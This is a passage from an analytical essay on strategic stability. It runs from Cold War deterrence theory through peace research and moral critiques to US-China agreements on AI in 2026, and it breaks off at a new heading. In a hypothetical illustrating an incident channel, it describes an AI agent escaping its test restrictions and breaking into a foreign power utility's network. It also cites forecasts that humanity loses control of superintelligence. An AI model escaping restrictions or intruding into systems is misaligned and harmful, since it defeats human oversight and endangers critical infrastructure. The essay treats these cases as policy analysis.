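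Gavin concludes that Schelling's work on arms control, which aimed to reduce the risk of an unwanted war, conflicted with his work on coercion, which aimed to exploit that risk. The two can be partly reconciled, because a limited nuclear threat is less likely to end in catastrophe if neither side would gain from an all-out strike. Someone who wants to make such threats therefore has his own reason to want secure forces on both sides. But he values stability partly because it makes coercion safer, and a peace researcher would not value it for that reason.

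### Planners who put advantage first

In January 1976 Nitze published an article on strategic stability in *Foreign Affairs*, answering Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon colleague who had compared the superpowers to apes on a treadmill and called for a halt to the arms race. Nitze defined stability as minimising both the possibility of nuclear war and the likelihood that either side would use nuclear arms for "decisive pressure in key areas of the world". This definition treats the two sides alike, and Schelling's plan for Berlin would count as destabilising under its second half. But *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, argues that Nitze conflated strategic stability with American strategic stability, because he always considered the world more stable when the United States was ahead.

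The quarrel continued that July, when Jimmy Carter, the Democratic candidate for president, met his advisers in Georgia. Warnke said the balance was not too bad and that a permanent treaty was the best way to preserve it. Nitze said that by the mid-1980s American forces retaliating after a Soviet first strike could kill only 4.5% of the Soviet population, too few to deter the attack. Others replied that he was assuming the worst about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. By September Nitze had drafted a paper urging Carter to seek a treaty of unlimited duration under which neither side could launch a first strike. Warnke could have accepted that aim, but the two men still disagreed about almost every weapon and treaty of the period.

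Colin Gray, a strategist who later advised the Reagan administration, thought such quarrels were unavoidable. In "Strategic Stability Reconsidered" (1980), he wrote that no useful "doctrine-neutral exploration of the idea of stability" was possible, because a debate about stability was really a debate about which forces and war plans deter best. If he was right, a planner who endorses stability is saying little more than that he wants deterrence to work.

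Gray thought deterrence required a plan for winning. In *Nuclear strategy*, a 1979 article, he warned that if deterrence failed, a president might have to choose between surrendering and carrying on without a clear strategy. The following year he and Keith Payne argued in "Victory Is Possible" that the United States should plan to defeat the Soviet Union while keeping American deaths to a level from which the country could recover. That requires the kind of missiles Schelling called bad weapons, ones able to destroy Soviet missiles, along with defences against any Soviet missiles that survive.

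By 2013, writing with Dale Walton in Colby and Gerson, Gray was willing to keep the term "strategic stability" if it covered politics as well as weapons. But he and Walton wanted the United States to remain the strongest single power and to be ready to win a war between great powers if it could not prevent one. They also suggested that greater inequality of power might have made the crisis of 1914 safer, because every great power then thought it could win with bearable losses, and a clearly weaker side might have backed down. They admitted that nobody can say how much inequality would have been enough. Still, someone persuaded by this argument could pursue superiority in the name of stability.

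Later scholars have made the case for advantage with more data. Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and reported in 2013 that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to get its way. His book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) argues that the United States benefits from superiority and that superiority does not make nuclear war more likely. But in a 2013 study of a different set of cases, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons did little to help states coerce others. The sample of nuclear crises is small, and the results depend on how crises and victories are defined, so this evidence cannot settle whether a government would lose much by giving up superiority.

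Keir Lieber and Daryl Press question whether stability will last. In 2006 they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it had a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. They later argued that better sensors and more accurate missiles were making nuclear forces in general easier to destroy. These findings give planners a reason to doubt that restraint will be reciprocated, though someone can accept them, be alarmed, and still want stability as a goal. Brendan Green's history of the late Cold War, *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), argues that American officials already had such doubts and used arms control partly to move the competition into areas where American technology was stronger.

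Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, took a position between Schelling's and Gray's in his chapter of the 2013 volume. He reports that during the Cold War few people disputed the value of removing the temptation to strike first, though some rejected strategic stability altogether as a delusion that would weaken deterrence. Like Kent, he worried that too much stability would weaken the American promise to defend Western Europe. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, raised this concern in the late 1970s.

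Colby therefore called a relationship strategically stable if neither side had a reason to use nuclear weapons except for "vindication of its vital interests in extreme circumstances". His definition keeps Schelling's aim of removing the fear that leads to pre-emption, but it deliberately leaves one motive for using nuclear weapons first. It also lets each government decide which of its interests are vital. If China counts Taiwan as a vital interest and the United States counts Taiwan's defence as one, the definition allows either to use nuclear weapons first over the island.

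Current American policy contains both strands. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes nuclear-armed states as "doubling down on deterrence rather than cooperation". One of its examples is Golden Dome, the enlarged American system of air and missile defence that President Trump announced in January 2025. On 5 August 2026, Colby told a US Strategic Command conference that a review of nuclear forces would look for limited nuclear options that could give the United States an advantage while controlling escalation. Liang (2026) writes in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that this probably means more tactical weapons, which have smaller yields and shorter ranges. Admiral Richard Correll, who leads Strategic Command, said that more of them would raise the threshold at which an adversary would consider using its own.

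At the same event, however, Colby came close to accepting mutual vulnerability with China, which the United States has traditionally refused to acknowledge. He said neither country could dominate absolutely because both have nuclear weapons. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reports that he was more worried about a regional war turning nuclear than about a surprise mass attack on the United States, because the consequences of such an attack would deter any country capable of it. Liang cites an NBC report that the review would put less weight on the ability to destroy an enemy's forces before they can retaliate. An unnamed congressional staffer told NBC that this did not match the president's position. The American government therefore seems to include both people who accept that neither side can disarm the other and people who want to change that.

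### Peace researchers who use the concept

Peace research became an academic field in the 1950s and 1960s. Peace researchers usually study the causes of war to end it, whereas arms controllers tend to take rivalry as given and try to make it safer. Some peace researchers have nevertheless used the concept of stability since the field began.

Lewis Fry Richardson, whose equations supplied the condition for a stable arms race, was a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. A steady level of armaments was not his ideal. He allowed the quantity in his equations to fall below zero and took negative values to mean cooperation, which he measured by trade. The same strong mutual reactions that drive two hostile states into an endless arms race can then carry two friendly ones towards ever closer cooperation. Richardson would have welcomed that outcome, even though the relationship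 is unstable.

The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. At the 1964 meeting in India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on how missile defences could intensify the arms race. Schelling and McNamara reasoned the same way, but the argument at first seemed strange to the Soviet government, which regarded defence as harmless. The two governments signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. Pugwash's contribution is hard to judge because officials were making the same argument by then. Still, the Pugwash scientists had helped spread an idea designed for living with nuclear weapons, even though their declared aim was to abolish them.

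The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has done the most to apply the concept to AI. It published three volumes on AI, strategic stability and nuclear risk in 2019 and 2020, covering the Euro-Atlantic region, East Asia and South Asia, and then a final report. In this work it treated strategic stability roughly as a state's confidence that its adversaries cannot undermine its nuclear deterrent, a definition that a strategist at RAND could also have used. SIPRI's 2025 study of military AI, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, is instead about the risk of nuclear escalation, including from AI in systems with no nuclear role. Readers need to agree on less to find this subject useful, because someone who thinks deterrence is immoral can still want to know what makes escalation more likely.

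Peace researchers can study how to keep deterrence stable without wanting it to last. SIPRI researchers, for example, study how AI could make deterrence fail because such a failure would be a disaster, and many of them would also like governments to disarm.

### Negative and positive peace

Johan Galtung, the Norwegian sociologist who founded the Peace Research Institute Oslo, gave the field its best-known reason for wanting more than the absence of war. In 1964 he distinguished negative peace, the absence of war and other direct violence, from positive peace, which he then described as the integration of human society. In "Violence, Peace, and Peace Research" (1969), he tied positive peace to social justice and argued that violence is present whenever people's lives are avoidably worse than they could have been. He counts a death from tuberculosis as structural violence if it happens in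 a world that has the medicine, even though no one person has attacked the victim, but not if it happened in the eighteenth century, when nobody could have prevented it.

Strategic stability in the narrow sense doesn't guarantee even negative peace, as the stability-instability paradox showed. Warner's second sense, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, is negative peace for those states alone. His third sense, harmonious relations, is closest to positive peace. When a peace researcher and a war planner both say they support "stability", the researcher may mean the third sense while the planner means the narrow one.

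Galtung also objected to deterrence itself. In the 1969 article, he wrote that a state displaying its nuclear weapons hurts nobody directly, but that the threat limits what other people can do and so can count as psychological violence. He pointed out that the balance of power is meant to limit people in this way. By this reasoning, two populations that refrain from war because each could be destroyed suffer a kind of violence as long as the balance holds. He still considered preventing war important, and he thought peace research should pursue both kinds of peace. His view rules out stable deterrence as the final goal, but it leaves room for measures that make nuclear war less likely in the meantime.

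Other critics object to how people use the concept of stability. Kjølv Egeland, a Norwegian political scientist, argues in "The Ideology of Nuclear Order" (2021) that talk of managing a nuclear order makes it look reasonable for the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely while promising to disarm. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did fieldwork among American weapons designers, examined in 1999 the common Western claim that deterrence would be unstable in poorer countries. He found that the dangers Western experts saw in India and Pakistan had close parallels in the superpowers' own record. Even if Schelling's test were sound, a government could use the idea of stability to excuse its own arsenal, so a peace researcher might agree with the theory but refuse to endorse stability as a public goal.

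The strongest official rejection comes from the states behind the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty. It entered into force in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The treaty forbids its members to possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and a second-strike capability keeps the peace only through the threat of use. In 2023 the members declared that attempts to justify nuclear deterrence gave false credence to the value of nuclear weapons for security. Like Schelling, these states do not want a nuclear first strike. But many of them would suffer from fallout and damaged harvests if deterrence between other countries failed, and they had no say in the decision to rely on it.

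### The bishops' conditions

The Catholic bishops of the United States gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" in *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter they approved in May 1983 by 238 votes to 9. The only purpose of deterrence had to be preventing others from using nuclear weapons, which excluded plans to prevail in a nuclear war. The United States had to be content with enough weapons to deter and give up the search for superiority. Governments also had to treat deterrence as a temporary step towards disarmament.

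The bishops gave almost the same advice as the theorists on one type of weapon. They opposed adding missiles that could quickly destroy the other side's missiles but were themselves vulnerable to attack, a combination that gives both sides a reason to shoot first.

The bishops' moral reasons conflicted with Schelling's balance, though, because its safety depended on a threat to cities. They held that nobody may deliberately kill civilians, even in retaliation for an attack on their own cities. A submarine missile aimed at Leningrad would have met Schelling's test for a stabilising weapon, but the bishops would have considered it sinful. Aiming it at missile silos instead would have reduced the moral problem but increased the Soviet fear of a first strike.

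Under the Catholic conditions, deterrence was acceptable only while governments kept disarming. In November 2017 Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as the threat to use them. The Catholic position had moved most of the way from Schelling's view to that of the ban treaty, although the logic of second-strike forces had not changed.

### What kind of agreement this is

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished two ways people with opposed values can live under the same arrangement. In a modus vivendi, each party accepts the arrangement only because it is the best it can get under the present balance of power, and would abandon it if the balance shifted far enough in its favour. In an overlapping consensus, the parties still disagree about religion or the good life, but each has its own moral reasons for supporting the arrangement and would keep supporting it if it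 became stronger. Rawls's example of a modus vivendi was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe, when both still believed that a ruler should suppress the other faith if he could.

A change in the odds can distinguish a government that keeps to the balance because a bid for superiority is too risky from one that thinks it wrong to dominate its rival. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first government values the present balance at 0, a successful bid at 50 and a failed bid at −20. At a 20% chance of success, a bid has an expected value of −6, so the government keeps to the balance. At a 40% chance, the expected value is 8, so it makes the bid. The second government counts even success as a loss, so it keeps to the balance at any odds.

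Colby writes that strategic stability emerged in the Cold War from the search for a way for two hostile superpowers to coexist, and the record mostly fits this account. Nixon signed the ABM Treaty, which was based on mutual vulnerability, although he wanted superiority. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, though the Bush administration said it wanted to defend against smaller states. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Some individuals, perhaps including McNamara, seem to have held the goal on principle, but the next leaders of their governments may think differently.

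The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement better describes the relationship between war planners and peace researchers. In such an agreement, people support the same decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. Two judges can agree that a contract is void, one because it harms the poor and the other because it harms trade. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy, proposing that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers cooperate on policies both groups favoured and leave their deeper disagreements unresolved.

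The bishops and the arms controllers had an agreement of this kind about vulnerable missiles aimed at other missiles, and scientists at Pugwash and officials in McNamara's Pentagon had one about missile defence. Such agreements can be valuable because a government can act on them before philosophers or enemies are reconciled. But each covers only the measure people have discussed, so the bishops' objection to a first-strike missile was no reason to expect them to approve of a second-strike missile aimed at a city.

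The third premise is therefore true only in a weak form. Many planners and many peace researchers agree that no state should be driven to launch a nuclear first strike by fear of suffering one, and they can often agree on steps to reduce that fear. They don't agree that populations should stay vulnerable permanently, or on how much stability matters compared with victory, the defence of allies, disarmament and justice. Gray and Galtung, who had little else in common, both thought that a stable order could be a bad one. In their 2013 chapter, Walton and Gray cite the peaceful revolutions of 1989, which ended a very stable division of Europe, as proof that stability is not inherently good.

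The evidence for even the weak form comes from prominent writers, most of them Western and many American, not from a survey of either profession. Schelling himself began his foreword to Colby and Gerson by asking whether strategic stability is "always, usually, or seldom, a good thing".

### Agreement among AI strategists

People who think about strategy for advanced AI disagree about what the technology will do, as well as about values. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort experts by their forecasts in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. Supporters of the dominance doctrine predict that the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to disarm or dominate all its rivals. Supporters of the extinction doctrine predict that humanity will lose control of such a system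 and probably die out or lose power permanently. Supporters of the replacement doctrine predict that AI will take over much human work without overturning the economy or the system of states.

The doctrines' forecasts have some implications for stability, though Amadori and colleagues do not examine them. Someone who accepts the dominance doctrine expects the present balance to disappear regardless of any agreements. In terms of the invented example, he predicts that a bid for superiority will soon have much more than a 20% chance of success. If he expects his own country to win, he has little to gain from a modus vivendi. If he expects it to come second, he has a strong motive to seek one, or to sabotage the leading country while he still can.

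Under the extinction doctrine, a balance between two states that are each building superintelligence could be stable in every strategic sense and still kill everyone. Some people who accept this doctrine might support stability for a different reason. They think competition encourages developers to cut corners on safety, so a calmer rivalry would leave more time for safety work. People who accept the replacement doctrine see no new reason for anyone to strike first, and may regard the other two groups' precautions as the main danger. Amadori and colleagues warn that a country that believes in dominance might take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI programme, which a country that believes in replacement would find unnecessary and provocative.

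The three groups could still reach an incompletely theorised agreement, in which they support the same measures for different reasons. All of them might support a crisis hotline between governments that run large AI programmes. They are unlikely to agree on whether a state should hold back from a lead it could win, because they make different forecasts of what the lead would be worth. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping makes people look more consistent than they are, since many experts hedge between doctrines.

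Two RAND papers from 2026 look for aims that do not depend on which forecasts are right. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI and keeping as many options open as possible, rather than to winning the race or slowing it. A government can follow much of this advice alone, for example by making its AI infrastructure more resilient, just as it can move its missiles onto submarines alone. Doing so requires no agreement about goals, and it is not evidence that such an agreement exists.

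*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the other paper, addresses the disagreement directly. It argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs an "ecosystem" of coexistence in which humans keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture with enough stability among competing actors to build that ecosystem. The paper explicitly treats stability as a means to human agency, which is a value. This is closer to the bishops' position than to the argument for stability as the goal, because someone who thought a stable balance was eroding human agency would have a reason to abandon that balance.

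*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026) introduces a Chinese translation of the RAND paper, produced by a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. The centre responded warmly to the paper, and the editors were most struck by the claim that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they lose the power to determine their own course. The centre adds that the views in the translation are not its own, and the translation does not imply that either government endorses them. The shared interest is also limited. Each country wants to protect its own self-determination, and a country that expected to reach a decisive advantage first could do so by taking away the other's. The two interests require the same policy only while neither side is confident of winning.

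## What governments mean by strategic stability

Official texts record what a government is willing to be held to, whatever its officials privately want. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly endorsed strategic stability in 1990, as did Russia and China in 2016 and 2025, and the American and Chinese presidents in May 2026. They all used the same term, though mostly not in Schelling's sense.

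### The American-Soviet definition of 1990

On 1 June 1990, at a summit in Washington, the United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement about the talks that would follow the nearly finished START treaty (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). They wanted agreements that would "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike". To that end, they would seek to put fewer warheads on each delivery vehicle, especially on heavy missiles and on land-based missiles carrying several warheads. They would also give priority to weapons likely to survive an attack.

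A hypothetical example shows why the number of warheads per missile matters so much. Suppose it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo, and each side has 100 missiles with ten warheads each. The side that strikes first can destroy all 100 of its rival's missiles with 20 of its own and have 80 left. If each missile carries only one warhead, the attacker can destroy only 50 missiles by firing all 100 of its own, leaving it with none and its rival with 50. The largest Soviet missile, which NATO called the SS-18, carried up to ten warheads.

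In this case two rivals shared a goal in the narrow sense, and they could act on it because they had agreed which weapons undermined it. START, which they signed in July 1991, required the Soviet Union to halve its heavy missiles. A second treaty in January 1993 would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. Russia had made it conditional on limits to missile defence, and gave it up in June 2002 when the United States left the ABM Treaty. The two governments' 1990 agreement was unusually precise, but in it they promised "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses" without defining "appropriate", and they later fell out over that question.

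### The wider Russian and Chinese usage

Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping signed a joint statement on global strategic stability in Beijing on 25 June 2016. Churkin and Wu (2016) submitted it to the United Nations for their governments in *Lettre datée du 8 juillet 2016, adressée au Secrétaire général*. The two presidents objected that people usually treat strategic stability as a purely military concept concerned with nuclear weapons. China Daily's *Global strategic stability* (2016), a short summary for English readers, more bluntly called the nuclear concept outdated.

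Putin and Xi proposed a definition with a political and a military part. Politically, countries should follow the UN Charter on the use of force, respect one another's legitimate interests and stay out of one another's political affairs. Militarily, they should keep their forces to the minimum their security requires and avoid any step, including forming or enlarging an alliance, that others might see as a threat and feel forced to counter.

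The military half resembles arms race stability, because it concerns build-ups that provoke other build-ups. But it judges an action by how the other side perceives it. If a small country joins an alliance and hosts no missiles, it does not affect anyone's ability to retaliate, yet by this standard the move is destabilizing if a large neighbour feels threatened. The political half is closer to harmonious relations, the broadest of Warner's three senses.

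Russia and China returned to the subject in Moscow on 8 May 2025. Part of their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) is classical deterrence theory. The two governments complain that some states are combining accurate missiles with missile defences so that they could strike first and then stop a weakened retaliation, the danger Kent called conditional survival. They also describe the link between offensive and defensive weapons as a fundamental principle of strategic stability, and accuse the United States of abandoning that principle with Golden Dome.

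In the rest of the statement, the two governments object to alliances near their frontiers, to American nuclear guarantees for allies, and to AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. They also demand an end to American "military biological activities". They mention military AI in only one sentence, about the need for more cooperation on it. They argue that preventing crises should take priority over attempts to "manage" confrontation, and that efforts to reduce strategic risks cannot last while one party encroaches on another's core interests.

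Both statements blame only other countries. Russia had annexed Crimea two years before the first and was in the fourth year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine when the second was issued. Neither mentions this or the growth of China's nuclear arsenal. The complaint about missile defence may still be right, since Kent reached a similar conclusion while working for the American side. But a definition that includes respect for everyone's legitimate interests makes it easy for a government to conclude that its rivals are causing instability.

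### The Beijing summit of May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, and both governments announced that he and Xi had agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts this relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity" but is mostly about business. It calls two new bodies the "cornerstone" of the agreement: a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods" and a Board of Investment. It also lists an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases.

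In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi says strategic stability should be positive, with cooperation as the mainstay; healthy, with competition kept within limits; constant, with manageable differences; and lasting, with the expectation of peace.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, added conditions in a briefing published by his ministry. His "bottom line" was that both sides must abide by the three joint communiqués and respect each other's social systems, development paths, core interests and right to development. The communiqués, of 1972, 1979 and 1982, deal largely with Taiwan. The United States acknowledged in them the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, and said in the 1982 communiqué that it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to the island.

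Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between the two countries, and that mishandling it would lead to "clashes and even conflicts". The White House fact sheet does not mention Taiwan. Although two nuclear powers had announced an agreement on strategic stability, neither the fact sheet nor the Chinese account of Xi's talks with Trump mentions their own nuclear forces. The fact sheet mentions only Iran's and North Korea's nuclear weapons, and the Chinese account mentions none. Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" and received a very positive response (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*), but Wang did not mention nuclear arms control.

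The table compares how four possible actions would count under each usage. The entries are inferences, since none of the texts works through cases like these.

| Action | US-Soviet statement, 1990 | Chinese accounts, 2026 | White House fact sheet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting more warheads on each missile in a silo | Destabilising | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Selling missile interceptors to Taiwan | No clear bearing | Destabilising | Not mentioned |
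| Tightening export controls on AI chips | No bearing | Destabilising, as a limit on China's development | Outside the Board of Trade's remit |
| Cancelling farm purchases | No bearing | Possibly destabilising | Breaks the agreement |

These differences have already affected what governments do. Davenport recalls that in July 2024 China cited American arms sales to Taiwan as its reason for ending bilateral talks on reducing nuclear risk. The sales posed no obvious threat to China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, while the talks might have made nuclear war less likely. China gave up talks that could have served stability in the narrow sense because it thought the United States had violated stability in the wide sense.

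### Disagreement about the formula

In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". In her view, Washington wanted economic calm, Beijing wanted political caution, and each could tell its public that it had got what it wanted. In *Xi-Trump summit*, Hong (2026) also finds that the two sides mean different things by stability in practice. She expects disputes over Taiwan and export controls to show whether those meanings are compatible.

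Nye reads the phrase less favorably in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. He compares the phrase with the labels China has given the relationship since 1997, when the two countries spoke of a "constructive strategic partnership". He thinks the new label marks a decline because it is the first to drop partnership and cooperation as the leading idea. He also notes that Xi told Japan's prime minister in October 2025 that he wanted a "constructive and stable" relationship, about a week before China and Japan fell out over Taiwan.

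The labels are suggestive but not decisive evidence. The "new type of major-country relations" that Xi proposed in 2013 didn't have partnership or cooperation in its name either, and Xi's 2026 definition still makes cooperation the mainstay. In *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, Rust (2026) sees the same change of language as progress. China used to reject competition as a description of the relationship, and Rust thinks that accepting limited competition makes it easier to discuss which kinds are harmful.

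Nye's more important claim is that Beijing can use the phrase to assign blame. If Washington sells arms to Taiwan or restricts exports, Beijing can accuse it of breaking an agreement that the American president endorsed. The German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* makes a similar argument, based on the Communist Party's practice of governing partly through fixed phrases whose meaning officials settle in advance. It warns that Beijing may follow such accusations with threats and retaliation, so that the agreement reduces stability. Both analyses underrate the possibility that Washington could use the phrase too. An American official objecting to China's nuclear build-up, or to military pressure on Taiwan, could quote Xi's own promise of "lasting stability".

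Chinese scholars have been open about how much they want the term to cover. *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, from the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, translates several of them. Shen Yi of Fudan University accepts that strategic stability began as a way to prevent nuclear war, but argues that the American-Soviet model doesn't fit China and the United States, which have very different nuclear forces and close economic ties. He says stability also requires the two governments to keep supply chains from breaking and technological cooperation from collapsing. His colleague Wu Xinbo welcomes the summit because a calmer relationship "wins time and space for our development". Someone who values stability because it gains them time has accepted a modus vivendi, and might want different terms later.

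Rust gives the best defence of the vagueness. He agrees that the phrase is broader and more abstract than the nuclear concept, but thinks two governments have to agree roughly on a goal before they can discuss how to reach it. He cites Da Wei of Tsinghua University, who believes Washington had never before accepted a concept that China proposed for the relationship. Da thinks this may help with an old disagreement over whether to settle specific problems first, as American officials want, or the overall relationship first, as Chinese officials want. Rust hopes the same goodwill could eventually extend to nuclear weapons, but adds that this would require the United States to accept mutual vulnerability with China.

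The first of the communiqués that Wang invoked, from 1972, is a good precedent for useful ambiguity. In it, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait held that there was one China, without saying that it agreed. The two governments have lived with that wording for more than fifty years, partly because each could interpret it in its own way.

But ambiguity stops helping when someone has to act. Trump said after the summit that he would like Taiwan to "stay the way it is", whereas Shen writes that keeping peace in the Strait does not mean maintaining the "divided status quo". Both can endorse stability today, but they want it to lead to opposite results.

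The Beijing formula fits what Sunstein calls an incompletely specified agreement, in which people accept the same general principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. It gives less guidance than the incompletely theorised agreement between the bishops and the arms controllers, because a government deciding on an arms sale needs to know what the principle requires in that case.

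### From nuclear weapons to AI

The two countries had made a more specific promise in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026). In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan notes that China considers AI's security risks to its ruling party as well as to other states. The two governments may therefore have had different reasons for agreeing. An American planner might worry most about a machine making a mistake, while a Chinese official might care more about keeping the weapons under the Party leadership's sole command.

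The promise still covers only the decision to launch, not the systems that inform it. If software chooses which radar signals reach a president, a human still decides, but the software may have strongly influenced the decision. Schelling's model of false alarms applies here, since a government could keep full human control and still launch because its warning system was wrong.

AI became a subject of the talks in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as part of trade consultations,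 which fits both the broad Chinese sense of stability and the American emphasis on business.

After the summit the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just superintelligence in the usual sense. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Trump and Xi agreed on the name, but the Chinese account that Lonergan quotes uses the term "AI". According to that account, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", should jointly prevent its misuse, and agree that it must stay under human control.

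On 6 November Lonergan still described the exchange as upcoming. Four days later Bessent said the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. These statements predate the meeting, so they do not show whether the exchange took place or what it produced.

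### Why an incident channel is not arms control

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, by which she means voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, in the hope of avoiding accidental escalation. The measures announced in September do not limit what either country may build, change the balance of AI power between them, or include verification or enforcement. They might count as arms control under Schelling and Halperin's definition, but not in the more common sense of agreed limits on weapons.

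Ellsberg's formula makes the difference clearer. The earlier state with exposed forces had a threshold of 0.40. Suppose a false alarm raises its estimate of the chance of an enemy attack from 0.05 to 0.50. If the rival calls, explains the alarm and is believed, the estimate might fall to 0.10, too low to justify a strike. But the threshold is still 0.40, and the next alarm will be just as dangerous if no call gets through. An arms agreement that led both sides to hide their missiles would raise the threshold to 0.83, so the original alarm would not justify a strike even without a call.

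The superpowers wanted both kinds of protection in 1990. Besides changing their missile forces, they promised to tell each other every year how they planned to change the size of their arsenals. They also promised further measures to prevent a nuclear war caused by accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough". The American-Chinese measures on AI correspond only to the second promise.

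A hypothetical case shows how governments could use an AI incident channel. During a test at an American company, an AI agent escapes its restrictions and breaks into the network of a Chinese power utility. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers but can't tell whether it is an accident or preparation for an attack. The US government shuts down the test and uses the channel to explain what happened and share technical details that help the utility remove the agent. If those details prove accurate, the Chinese government has some reason to believe the rest of the message.

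However, a government planning an attack would also want to call it an accident, so that claim alone would prove little. The American government might prefer to keep quiet, because the details would expose a weakness in one of its leading companies. It would also have to learn of the incident before it could report it.

The closest Cold War precedent is probably the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of certain accidents involving nuclear weapons. Such arrangements depend on the message reaching the right person. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack.

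They also depend on both sides wanting to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to Rust, a lasting disagreement lies behind such episodes. American officials want emergency channels to keep working whatever else goes wrong, while Chinese officials worry that such channels make it safer for Washington to provoke a crisis. China's 2025 statement with Russia reflects the Chinese view by tying risk reduction to respect for core interests. On that reasoning, China could close a channel meant for AI accidents over an arms sale to Taiwan, just as it ended the nuclear talks over one in 2024.

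Neither government has agreed to give up the race. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. *The Straits Times* reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two countries can therefore cooperate to prevent misunderstandings while each hopes to gain an advantage that the other would fear.

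### How much a shared phrase proves

The formula has kept changing since May. Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) describes the version after two summits as a relationship of strategic stability "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity", which puts the Chinese theme of respect before the American themes of fairness and reciprocity. Two days earlier, Bessent had spoken of "a constructive relationship on the basis of balance and reciprocity", a phrase that includes neither "respect" nor "strategic stability". Officials can make such changes easily, so the wording tells us little about their goals.

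When two governments endorse the same phrase, each sees some advantage in appearing to agree. This helps officials who want better relations, because they can cite the phrase in arguments with colleagues who don't. But a shared endorsement doesn't show that the two governments would recognise the same act as destabilising, or would give up anything to prevent it, so it is weak evidence that rivals already share stability as a goal.

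The START treaty was better evidence of a shared goal, at least while both sides kept to it. They destroyed missiles they had paid for and let the other side's inspectors into their bases. AI has no equivalent yet. The incident channel could provide a modest one the first time a government uses it to report a failure it could have hidden.

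## How advanced AI could give someone a reason to strike first

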